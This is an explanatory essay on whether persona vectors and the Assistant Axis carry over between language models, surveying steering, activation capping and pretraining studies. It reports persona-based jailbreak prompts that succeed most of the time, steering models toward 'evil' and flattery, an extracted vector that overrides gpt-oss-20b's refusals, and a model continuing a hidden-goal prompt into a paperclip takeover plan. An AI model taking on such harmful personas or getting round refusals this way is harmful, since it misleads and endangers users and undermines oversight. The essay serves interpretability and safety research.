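# Does Persona Geometry Transfer Between Language Models? The Argument from Representational Universality

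## Persona geometry, the universality hypothesis and four meanings of transfer

A large language model can write in the voice of many characters, such as a pirate, a tax adviser, or the polite assistant that most people meet in a chat product. Researchers have found that when the character changes, the network's internal numbers shift along particular directions. Persona geometry is the arrangement of those directions, meaning which characters lie close together, which lie opposite each other, and how few dimensions account for most of the differences among them.

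Measuring persona geometry requires access to the network's internals. Outsiders have that access for open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, but not for most of the strongest commercial systems. This raises the question of whether a pattern found in a handful of open models transfers to a model that nobody outside its developer has inspected. One argument that it does starts from universality, the idea that separately trained networks end up learning much the same things. If that is right, a measurement on a small public model is also evidence about a large private one. The argument depends heavily on what "the same" means, and defining that takes a little linear algebra.

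### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called the token's activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds its output to the list it received, and the running total is called the residual stream. The length of the list is the model's width. Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, has a width of 3,584, so each of its activations is a point in a 3,584-dimensional space.

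A direction in that space is a combination of the individual entries in fixed proportions. Researchers mostly compare two directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions, and it does not depend on their lengths.

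Principal component analysis can summarise hundreds of vectors. It subtracts the average vector, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction is a component, and the cosine between a role's vector and a component is that role's loading. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (Geng, Abend and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to vectors for 385 personality scales in Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct. The first component accounted for 37% of the variance and the second for 22%. Scales such as knowledgeable–ignorant dominated the first component, and scales such as warm–cold dominated the second. In 1968, psychologists had found roughly the same two dimensions in human judgements of trait words.

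Once researchers have a direction they can read it or write to it. Reading, or probing, means measuring how strongly an activation points along the direction. Geng and colleagues fed the model lines spoken by 256 fictional characters, none of whom had served in building the vectors, and scored the activations against every trait direction. The resulting profiles agreed with human ratings of the same characters at a median correlation of 0.33. Writing, or steering, means adding a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, used this version:

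h ← h + c · μ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the activation, v the direction, ‖v‖ its length, and μ the average length of the model's activations at that layer. The coefficient c gives the size of the push as a fraction of that average length, so it can be compared between networks whose activations differ in scale.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object to the common practice of treating probes and steering vectors as interchangeable. Both are lists of numbers as long as the model is wide, but they transform differently when the coordinates of the activation space change. If we multiply every activation by an invertible matrix M, a steering vector v becomes Mv, while a probe w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to keep giving the same readings. The two rules coincide when M is a rotation, but not when it stretches the space unevenly. A direction that reads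 out a persona in a new model therefore still needs a separate test before anyone can claim that it controls the persona.

### Extracting a persona vector

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), which presents a paper by Runjin Chen and colleagues, introduced the method that most later work adapts. A persona vector is the difference between two averages:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

The first term is the mean activation over responses that show a trait, and the second is the mean over responses that do not. The researcher writes one instruction that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it, and has the model answer the same questions under both. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait, and the researcher discards answers that miss the threshold. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also discard incoherent answers. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages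 the residual stream over the generated tokens at one layer, then averages over the answers in each group and subtracts the second mean from the first.

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of answers share, such as the topic and the language, and leaves the trait plus anything else that differed. Steering tests whether the resulting vector captures the trait. When Anthropic added the "evil" vector to Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the models talked about unethical acts, and adding the "sycophancy" vector produced flattery.

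Choices within the recipe affect the geometry. Geng and colleagues subtracted one pole of a scale from its opposite (joyful from miserable, for example) and put the names of fictional characters into the prompts. They then correlated the trait-by-trait similarities with similarities computed from human ratings. On the 220 traits that allowed a comparison, the correlation was 0.775 with names in the prompt and 0.635 without. A difference between two models' persona geometries may therefore come from the prompts rather than the models, unless both were measured with the same recipe. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the approach from traits to whole characters by averaging a model's activations while it plays each role. The axis runs from the average of those roles to the model's default Assistant.

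### The universality hypothesis in 2020

The idea that such findings might carry over between networks is older than persona vectors. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) makes three claims about neural networks and labels all of them speculative. The third is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a direction that responds to some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

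Olah and colleagues drew their evidence from image classifiers. They found curve detectors in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), along with a less obvious kind of unit that responds to fine detail on one side of its receptive field and coarse detail on the other. They called this evidence anecdotal and warned that two units can correlate strongly yet represent different features, as a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies would. That caution still applies. A proper test would characterise several features, find them in many models, and show that the same weights connect them. They also allowed for a middle case, where some lessons transfer between models and researchers have to learn the rest afresh for each one.

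Later work on circuits looks more like that middle case than either extreme. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* compared pairs of large vision models and found that a few hundred shared features were typically enough to recover 89–98% of the full circuits' classification accuracy in both models. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* traced how transformers of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare numbers. The Qwen models used a consistent circuit built on a few attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). In other families, the relevant information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components, though the models behaved similarly on the task.

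Almost any system that processes images can use curve detectors, but what a model does with a persona depends on the text it learned from and on post-training, the later stage in which each company shapes its own assistant. The 2020 hypothesis gives a reason to look for shared persona structure, but little reason to assume it exists.

### Why raw vectors from two models cannot be compared

The obvious test, taking the cosine between the "evil" vectors extracted from two models, requires the models to have the same width, because the dot product is undefined for vectors with different numbers of entries.

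Comparing coordinates directly also fails when two models have the same width. Every component of a transformer reads from the residual stream and writes to it through a matrix. If we rotate the whole stream and build the opposite rotation into all the matrices, the network computes exactly the same function with different weights and activations, apart from some details of normalisation. Nothing in theory makes training prefer one of these versions. In practice the coordinates are a little less arbitrary. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* starts from evidence that individual coordinates have special significance, and provisionally attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales each coordinate separately. But this makes coordinates special only within one network, and does not match the twelfth coordinate of one model with the twelfth coordinate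 of another.

An example in two dimensions makes the problem concrete. Three roles have these vectors in two models:

| Role | Model A | Model B | Cosine between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| Auditor | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 0 |
| Toddler | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0 |

Model B is model A after a quarter turn, so every angle and distance among the roles is the same in both models, as is the share of variance that each principal component takes. Within each model, the dot product of pirate and auditor is −4, the dot product of toddler with either of them is 0, and the squared lengths are 4 for pirate and auditor and 1 for toddler. The last column alone would suggest that the two models have nothing in common.

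Suppose model C is model A with the second coordinate multiplied by six. The pirate and the auditor stay where they were, and the toddler moves to (0, 6). A linear map still converts A into C exactly, but the geometry has changed. In A the pirate is closer to the toddler (2.2 away) than to the auditor (4 away), but in C the auditor is closer because the toddler is now 6.3 away. The first principal component in A separates the pirate from the auditor and explains 92% of the variance. In C it separates the toddler from the other two and explains 75%.

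Yao and colleagues classify such transformations by what they preserve. Rotations and shifts preserve distances. Uniform rescaling changes distances but preserves angles and nearest neighbours. A general invertible linear map can change those too, and preserves only cruder properties, such as which points lie on a common line. A claim that two models have "the same persona geometry" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which of these changes count as harmless.

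Yao and colleagues cite a known result that when a model's representations have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs being compared, a similarity measure invariant to every invertible linear map generally cannot distinguish two representations. A few hundred role vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions easily meet that condition, so comparing persona geometries requires a stricter measure, usually one based on angles.

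### Four meanings of transfer

Here, the source is the model in which someone measured a persona, and the target is the model to which they apply the finding. Saying that the finding "transfers" can mean four things.

Method transfer, the most modest of the four meanings, holds when the same extraction procedure, run from scratch in the target model, finds a usable direction there. It is confirmed if the resulting vector steers the target towards the trait and random vectors of the same length do not. It fails if the procedure yields no vector, or one that has no effect. The procedure tends to need small changes between models. Moskvoretskii and colleagues, for example, had to replace the system prompt with a third-person description of a character, because models that have only been pretrained do not reliably follow instructions.

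Structure transfer means that the persona vectors have the same relations to one another in the target model as in the source. To test it, a researcher computes the cosine (or correlation) between every pair of traits in each model and checks whether the two tables agree. Geng and colleagues used this method to compare a model with people. Their 385 scales give 73,920 pairs, and the model's table correlated with the human one at 0.765, far outside the range that shuffling the traits produced. After they removed pairs that people treat as near-synonyms, the correlation was 0.708. Between two models, a correlation no better than shuffling produces would refute structure transfer, and one that vanished without the near-synonyms would mean that little structure had transferred.

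Direction transfer requires a vector taken from the source model to work in the target after conversion by a fitted map, a linear function estimated from both models' activations on the same texts. It holds if the converted vector steers the target towards the intended trait, and fails if the converted vector does no better than a random one sent through the same map. Steering is a lenient test, because a converted vector can work without being the vector that the target's own data would give. Within the training history of a single model, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that early persona vectors still steered the finished model although their cosine with the final pretraining vector was only about 0.3.

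Effect transfer means that the size of a persona effect in the source model predicts its size in the target. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures an effect as the change in the log odds of an answer when one attribute in the prompt changes, for instance from a low to a high tolerance for risk. Transfer is confirmed if the source's pattern improves predictions on new questions in the target beyond what a simple rescaling fitted to the target's own answers achieves. If it adds nothing to that rescaling, the apparent transfer came from the target data. Zhou and colleagues conclude that effects can be "predictable without being portable".

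Evidence for one kind of transfer may not establish the others. The same extraction procedure would work equally well in models A and C, even though their principal components differ, so method transfer does not imply structure transfer. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the Assistant Axis by direct subtraction in any new model, because the first principal component is not guaranteed to correspond to it in every model.

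Matching structure without a map is not enough for a direction to transfer either. Models A and B have identical structure, yet adding A's pirate vector (2, 0) to model B pushes it directly away from the toddler and no nearer to the pirate. Correcting this requires finding the rotation between the models, which takes activations from both, and outsiders do not have those for a closed model. A perfect map can also exist between different structures, as it does between models A and C. If a pure rotation carried every persona vector onto its counterpart, the structures would match, but a fitted map need not be a rotation. A matching arrangement of vectors also does not establish that a model uses them when it answers, a limit that Geng and colleagues state for their own result. Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms, as the work on number comparison shows.

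### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms the argument from universality runs as follows.

1. Separately trained networks converge on similar representations.
2. Persona structure is among the things that converge.
3. An unseen frontier model belongs to the same class of networks as the ones researchers have measured.
4. Therefore its persona geometry will match theirs.

Geng and colleagues make a version of this argument from a single model. They reason that because a system that learned about people only from text recovered the organisation found in people, the structure is plausibly latent in language. They therefore expect other systems trained on human language to develop the same axes, but say that this convergence "remains untested".

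Even replicating their result in a second model would be weaker evidence of transfer between models than it seems. If two models each correlate at 0.765 with the human table, the correlation between the models could be as low as about 0.17. If their departures from the human table were unrelated, it would be about 0.59. These departures matter because anyone worried about an unusual persona in a frontier model is worried about what human ratings would not predict.

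The second premise does not follow from the first. Two networks could represent text similarly on average, across all kinds of text, but arrange characters differently, particularly if companies train different assistants into them. The third premise has a different problem. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) observes that interpretability researchers study a sample of models but cannot say what population it represents. He describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and lists five respects in which a finding might carry over: function, timing during training, position in the network, relations to other components, and geometric configuration.

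His own experiment shows how these can differ. Trott took nine random seeds of each of four small models from the Pythia family and looked for attention heads that attend to the preceding token. These heads tended to appear at around 1,000 training steps, and they developed in strikingly similar ways across seeds of the same model. Their positions in the network varied considerably more. All the models had the same training data, and the seeds of each model also shared an architecture. A frontier model may differ from the measured ones on all three of Trott's counts.

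The conclusion is also ambiguous, because "match" could mean any of the four kinds of transfer, and the premises speak most directly to structure.

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks become more capable. Research on this hypothesis tests premise 1, as do attempts to match individual features between separately trained networks. Researchers have tested premise 2 more directly by comparing the Assistant Axis across three open-weight models, tracing persona directions back into early pretraining, and using fitted maps to carry a persona vector from one model into another. Work on emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful dataset, also tests premise 2, because if several distinct directions can produce the same misaligned character, there may be no single direction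 for networks to converge on.

The prediction experiments of Zhou and colleagues are relevant to the conclusion if "match" includes the size of persona effects. Premise 3 is the one outsiders cannot test directly, so the case for it has to come from what they know about how frontier models are built and behave.

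## The Assistant Axis in three open-weight models

If persona structure converges, the same measurement should give the same result in different models. Lu and colleagues made that measurement in the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B (Google), Qwen 3 32B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.3 70B (Meta). All three are dense transformers, which use every parameter on every token, and none reasoned at length before answering (the researchers switched off Qwen's reasoning mode).

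### From 275 roles to a few components

The researchers drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model. The roles range from ordinary ones, like gamer and consultant, to strange ones, like oracle and hive. For each role, Claude wrote five system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. The researchers also prepared 240 questions that different characters ought to answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. To capture the default Assistant, the researchers collected another 1,200 responses using neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", or no instructions.

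A model told to play a ghost does not always do so, so a judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (the model still calls itself an AI but takes on some of the character) and no role-play. The researchers discarded the responses with no role-play and kept the other two groups separate, so a single role can have two vectors, for example "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They kept a role if at least ten of its responses fell into one of those two groups. Each vector is the average activation at the model's middle layer over all the response tokens.

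This left 448 vectors in Gemma, 463 in Qwen and 377 in Llama. The researchers ran principal component analysis on each model's set. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. The size of the set does not explain this difference, since Llama had the fewest vectors and required the most components. On 18,777 Assistant responses from a public chat dataset, the components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues think the remainder probably reflects the content and syntax of the responses.

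In each model, the first component has fantastical characters (bard, ghost, leviathan) at one end and roles close to a typical chatbot (evaluator, reviewer, consultant) at the other. When the researchers projected the default Assistant onto this component, it landed 3% of the range away from the most extreme role. On the other nine of the top ten components, it was at least 27% of the range away from either end.

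They then computed the Assistant Axis itself, averaging only the full role-play vectors to get the average role. Its cosine with the first component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at every layer. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so the match is strong, but a cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees. This gap supports their advice not to rely on the first component in a new model. If the list of roles contained only office jobs, that component might separate sociable jobs from solitary ones and have little to do with the Assistant.

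### Comparing components between models

Raw components from two models are as hard to compare as raw persona vectors, so Lu and colleagues compared role loadings instead. Each loading is computed from two vectors in the same model, so rotating that model's activation space doesn't change the loading. Each component becomes a list of loadings, one per role, and researchers can match lists from two models by role name even if the models have different widths.

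The earlier example of the pirate, the auditor and the toddler shows how this works. In model A their loadings on the first component are 0.99, −0.99 and 0. Model B, which is A after a quarter turn, has the same three loadings, so the correlation between the lists is 1, although every raw cosine between the two models was 0. In model C, which stretches one coordinate by six, the loadings are −0.71, −0.71 and 1, and their correlation with A's is 0. The measure therefore ignores rotation but registers a change of shape, as a comparison of persona geometry should. (The sign of a component is arbitrary, so a researcher may have to flip one list first.)

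The correlations for the three real models are as follows. The trait rows come from a second run of the pipeline, which used 240 character traits instead of roles.

| Component | Qwen and Llama | Gemma with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Roles, first | above 0.92 | above 0.92 |
| Roles, second | 0.89 | below 0.61 |
| Roles, third | 0.56 | close to 0 |
| Traits, first | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
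| Traits, second | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Traits, third | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

For roles, agreement between the models is very high on the first component and drops on later ones. The second component in Qwen and Llama runs from collective entities such as swarm and hive to individuals such as the teenager and the procrastinator. In Gemma it seems to run from informal roles to systematic ones. On the third component, even Qwen and Llama share only about 31% of the variance in their loadings (a correlation of 0.56, squared). The researchers named these axes from the roles at each end, and they put question marks after their labels for the third.

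Gemma's labels need particular caution because they, and possibly the correlations, could describe the wrong version of the model. The example roles that Lu and colleagues print for Gemma in their main comparison are identical to those an appendix lists for the base model, the version before post-training. The appendix lists different roles for the finished model, and Lu and colleagues do not explain the mismatch.

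Two models can also share structure despite a low correlation on their second or third components. Components are ordered by variance, so axes that account for similar amounts can swap places between models, or mix. Gemma could have a collective–individual axis as a later component, and comparing only the second components would miss it. Comparing the full table of similarities between roles, the test of structure transfer described earlier, would avoid this problem. It would also cover the part of the geometry outside the top three components, which is larger in Llama than in Gemma.

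The results for traits are much more even, with correlations of at least 0.70 on all three components. The number of components needed to explain 70% of the variance is also closer, at 4 for Gemma and Qwen and 7 for Llama. How similar the three models look beyond the first component therefore depends on whether the researcher samples roles or traits. This may be because a trait vector is the difference between two sets of responses, which cancels what they share, while a role vector is a plain average.

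The default Assistant also has a slightly different position in each model. The traits closest to it include calm and methodical in Gemma, pensive and educational in Qwen, and strategic, patient and diplomatic in Llama. This is roughly what one would expect if three companies had trained different assistants on top of a similar range of characters.

### Steering and capping

To test whether the axis controls behaviour, Lu and colleagues steered each model along its own axis, scaling the push to the model's average activation length. They picked 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which an unsteered model usually plays while calling itself an AI. Then they asked questions like "Who are you?" while pushing the activations away from the Assistant.

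Steering away from the Assistant made all three models give up the Assistant identity more often, but they replaced it with different things. Qwen tended to claim to be human and invent a life story. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, it said it had been born in São Paulo. Gemma rarely claimed to be human and gave itself nonhuman identities. Llama was the most likely to drop the Assistant identity, and it took on human and nonhuman characters equally often. With stronger steering, Gemma and Llama began writing mystical, theatrical prose. Qwen eventually did too, though it often kept inventing human experiences.

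Steering towards the Assistant had more uniform results. The researchers used 1,100 prompts that assign the model a persona to elicit a harmful answer. These succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without the persona. Steering towards the Assistant significantly reduced harmful responses in all three models, mostly by leading them to give harmless answers rather than refuse.

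The axis also behaved similarly in all three models during longer conversations. Other language models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Coding and writing help kept the activations near the Assistant end, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions of AI moved them away from it. Harmful answers were more likely when the activations were far from the Assistant end, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon personas, for example, are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

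Constant steering affects every response, including good ones. Activation capping intervenes only when the projection onto the axis drops below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it. If the threshold is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the projection to 5. A projection of 6 is already above the threshold, so the formula leaves h unchanged.

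Lu and colleagues searched for good capping settings in Qwen and Llama. In both models, the best threshold was the 25th percentile of the projections they had recorded while building the role vectors. They capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. These settings reduced harmful responses to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

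The rule for choosing the threshold carried over from one model to the other, and both layer ranges start roughly 70% of the way through the network. The threshold itself did not carry over, because a percentile of Qwen's projections is a number on Qwen's scale. The axis and the exact layers also came from each model separately. This is good evidence for method transfer but not for direction transfer, because nobody moved a vector from one model to another. Capping a fourth model would require that model's own activations to compute the axis, choose the layers and set the threshold.

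### Could the prompts have produced the agreement?

The three models received the same roles, system prompts and questions, and the same judge filtered their answers, which could account for some of the 0.92. The role vectors are averages over response tokens, so they reflect the wording as well as any character behind it. A model playing a bard writes something like verse, and a model playing an evaluator writes orderly assessments, so any system that can tell verse from a report would put the two roles far apart. The judge makes the responses still more alike across models by removing those it rates as not fitting the role. The role list also contains many ghosts and many consultants, so the main contrast is built in before any model is run.

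The prompts cannot have determined all of the components, because Gemma differs from the other two models on the second and third. But they could still explain the agreement on the first component, where it is strongest, because the largest contrast in the text is the one most likely to dominate that component. The conversations about therapy and philosophy are slightly better evidence against this explanation, since they were not among the extraction questions, but the three models talked to the same kinds of simulated users in those conversations too. Gemma's base model gave nearly the same components when it only read what the finished model had written. This fits the idea that much of the geometry comes from the text, though the two versions also share most of their training.

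Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) reran the pipeline in Qwen 3 32B for *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one, and two of their own independent runs agreed at 0.969, so the smaller sample made almost no difference. This is some evidence that it hardly matters which prompts a researcher picks from a single English pool.

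Then they had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, translate the same prompts and questions into 30 other languages and extracted an axis in each. The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili, with a mean of 0.743. Noise explains only a small part of these differences, because the axes from two separate Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. Languages with more text on the web generally had axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception at 0.621, even though the model comes from a Chinese company. No native speakers checked the translations, so poor wording may explain some of the gap.

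Yoo and colleagues found some similarity between the axes: in 26 of the 31 languages, the word that the axis most disposed the model to produce was "recommendations" or "policies". But the thresholds did not transfer between languages. When the cap was calibrated on English, the model's default state fell below the threshold in all 30 other languages, so the cap would have altered normal behaviour in each of them.

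So an Assistant Axis depends on the stimuli as well as the model, even when the stimuli keep their meaning. The trend with language resources also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (rank correlation 0.834) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.482). This is another similarity among the three models, but it again comes from giving them all the same translated prompts. Translation is also an imperfect test of the objection, because a new language changes what the model processes as well as how the researcher worded the prompt.

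A better control would test every model on two sets of prompts and questions, written independently by two groups for the same list of roles and scored by different judges. In the simplest case, a role's loading is the sum of a part common to all models and prompts, a part specific to the model and a part specific to the prompts. The correlation between Qwen's loadings on one set and Llama's on the other would then estimate the common part alone. If it stayed near 0.92, the shared prompts, questions and judge would not be responsible for the agreement, but if it dropped to 0.6, they would account for roughly a third of the original correlation.

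This design still uses the same list of roles, because the comparison matches loadings by role name. To test the effect of that list, a researcher could replace the language model with something that has no personas, such as a table of word counts. If principal component analysis on the word counts of the responses gave loadings that correlated at 0.9 with Qwen's, then a correlation of 0.92 between Qwen and Llama would be little evidence about how either model represents characters. If the word counts gave 0.3, the objection would be much weaker.

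I don't expect the objection to invalidate the whole result, because steering along the axis changes behaviour in all three models, and wording alone does not obviously explain that. But steering supports the claim that the method transfers, and the dispute is over whether the structures match. On that question, I read the 0.92 as an upper limit on how much of the agreement comes from the models.

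### A wider audit in two other models

Lu and colleagues looked at what characters have in common across models. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) instead examines how Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b respond to steering on individual traits. It covers 53 traits in four groups: clinician behaviour, general style and personality, elementary teaching, and agentic work (multi-step tasks done with some independence). Zeng and colleagues extracted a persona vector for each trait in each model.

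A judge scored how strongly each response expressed the trait on a scale from 0 to 100, first without steering and then with the vector added at increasing strengths. A trait is natural if the unsteered score is at least 70 and the strongest steering adds no more than 10 points. It is steerable if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10. It is intractable if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering barely raises it, or if the extraction fails. Each table cell gives the number of natural, steerable and intractable traits, in that order.

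| Group | Traits | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 / 10 / 1 | 6 / 10 / 1 |
| General | 19 | 3 / 16 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 6 / 2 / 0 | 7 / 1 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 9 / 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 / 0 |
| Total | 53 | 24 / 28 / 1 | 29 / 18 / 5, plus "evil" |

"Evil" stands apart because gpt-oss-20b refused to write the examples that the extraction needs.

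These counts imply that the two models differ in steerability on at least 12 of the 53 traits (23%). At least nine of these are general traits, or 47% of that group. The models don't differ on any agentic traits, and they differ on only one teaching trait (passionate, which is steerable only in Qwen). They also differ on two clinician traits, one intractable only in Qwen and the other only in gpt-oss-20b. Both models could be steered towards sycophancy, hallucination, exaggeration, sarcasm and rudeness, but several personality traits that were easy to steer in Qwen were hard to steer in gpt-oss-20b.

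The figure of 12 is imprecise, because up to 10 traits in a model changed their label when Zeng and colleagues moved the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15. One of the two models, gpt-oss-20b, was also the judge, so it graded its own answers. The study had no random vectors for comparison, so any vector of that size might have produced some of the gains. Zeng and colleagues call the contrasts between the models exploratory, because the two differ in family, size and post-training at once.

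The sizes of the gains differ more consistently between models than the labels do. At the highest strength, steering raised the average score on general traits by 21.4 points in Qwen and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, and on clinician traits by 18.4 and 11.6 points, respectively. Predicting gpt-oss-20b's gains from Qwen's would overestimate them by more than half. Part of that gap could arise because the steering strength multiplies each model's own raw vector, and the same multiplier may produce a larger change, relative to the other activations, in one model than in the other.

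Models can also agree on the labels without having similar representations. A trait is labelled natural when the model already shows it by default, and both companies wanted a capable, cooperative assistant. A psychologist who had not seen the results judged which of the 17 clinician traits were desirable, and those judgements matched the models' defaults on 16 of them. Training towards the same kind of assistant could produce that pattern even if the networks stored the traits quite differently. Two models could also have identical arrangements of persona vectors and still get different labels, if their default characters were at different points in the arrangement.

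The standard procedure found no usable "evil" direction in gpt-oss-20b, but the model could still be steered with one taken from a fine-tuned version, so a failed extraction should be interpreted cautiously. Zeng and colleagues extracted the vector from a publicly available version that someone had fine-tuned to remove its restraints, then added it to the original model. The average evil score rose as high as 61.6 out of 100, though scores varied widely between responses. When the original model still refused, it tended to do so partway through its written reasoning, after it had started towards a harmful answer.

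## Persona directions that form early in pretraining

Google, Alibaba and Meta built Gemma, Qwen and Llama separately, so any real agreement between the models' persona structures needs an explanation. The usual candidate is their training text. In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token of web pages, books, code and conversations. Much of that text has a speaker, and the speaker's traits help predict the next words. A character who has been rude for three pages will probably be rude on the fourth. Traits also occur together, so someone who enjoys insulting people is more likely than average to be cruel. Two models trained on similar text learn from the same regularities, and if both represent traits as directions, the rude and cruel directions should lie close together in each.

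This argument supports structure transfer at most. It gives no reason to expect that the two models use the same coordinates or that a persona changes their answers by the same amount.

### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how a chatbot's character could come from this kind of learning. They argue that during pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters based on those in its data, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then refines the model's picture of one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. They compare the pretrained model to an author who has to work out what each character wants before writing a scene. They credit the idea to earlier work, citing versions of it going back to 2022.

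On this account, every post-training example is evidence about who the Assistant is, because only some kinds of character would respond to the prompt in that way. This also explains some odd behaviour. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for the AI in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it very unlikely that post-training rewarded this goal, and conclude that the model drew on AI characters from its pretraining data.

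*Story Imprinting* (2026) tests a similar idea. The researchers fine-tuned models on synthetic stories and checked whether the Assistant then showed the characters' traits in ordinary conversation. After training on stories in which helper characters became harmful when insulted, the Assistant also became harmful when insulted.

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into separate features, also provide evidence. They usually still work when researchers train them on a pretrained model and apply them to its post-trained version. In one study that Marks and colleagues cite, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, in which case researchers would overestimate how much the model inherits. They are also unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and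 think heavier post-training could make their account less complete. Some of their evidence comes from the work on persona vectors and the Assistant Axis, which Lindsey co-wrote, so their account and those results do not support each other independently.

The persona selection model relates two stages of one model's training. Extending it to models from two companies requires the further assumption that both learned the same characters in the same arrangement.

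### Persona vectors during OLMo-3's training

If characters come from pretraining, researchers should be able to extract persona vectors before post-training begins. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried this with OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. They studied four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 checkpoints between 4.2 billion and 6.1 trillion training tokens, most of them early.

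Each extraction prompt described a man called Alex as having the trait or its opposite, then began a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". Combining 20 situations with five styles of description gave 100 prompts per trait. The researchers kept the continuations that GPT-4.1-mini scored above 50 for both the trait and coherence. They then steered the same checkpoint with the resulting vector while it continued 20 new situations, ten times each, without a description of Alex's character. They measured success as the average trait score with steering minus the average without it.

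The first usable vectors appeared at about 0.22% of training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The steerability of evil had already levelled off by then, while humour was barely steerable even at the end of pretraining. In an unsteered continuation at 21 billion tokens, a character named Alex dealt with business competitors by making things nobody else could make, whereas he killed them in the continuation with the evil vector added.

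Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, and neither did vectors built from the same continuations with shuffled labels. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, but these could still be modest in absolute terms. In the final pretrained model, for example, steering raised the average evil score from 1.6 to about 14, with wide variation between answers.

The traits may have formed earlier than 0.22% of the way through pretraining, because the method only works once a model can write coherent text about them. An earlier checkpoint could represent cruelty, for example, before it can write coherently about it.

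The early vectors also steered the finished assistant, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, though later vectors generally worked better. Post-training had weakened some traits more than others. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps these directions instead of creating new ones.

No fitted map was necessary because the checkpoints come from the same network at different points in training. Training changes the weights gradually, so the coordinates at one checkpoint roughly match those at the next. Separately trained networks do not share this history, so the result does not show that a vector from one would work in another.

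The vectors kept changing after they first appeared, and moved most early in training. The evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel, as one might expect of traits that often occur together in text, while the sycophantic vector stayed close to where it started. Evil continuations also became more sadistic, and sycophantic ones relied less on avoiding the problem. An "evil" vector from early in training therefore represents a somewhat different character from one taken at the end.

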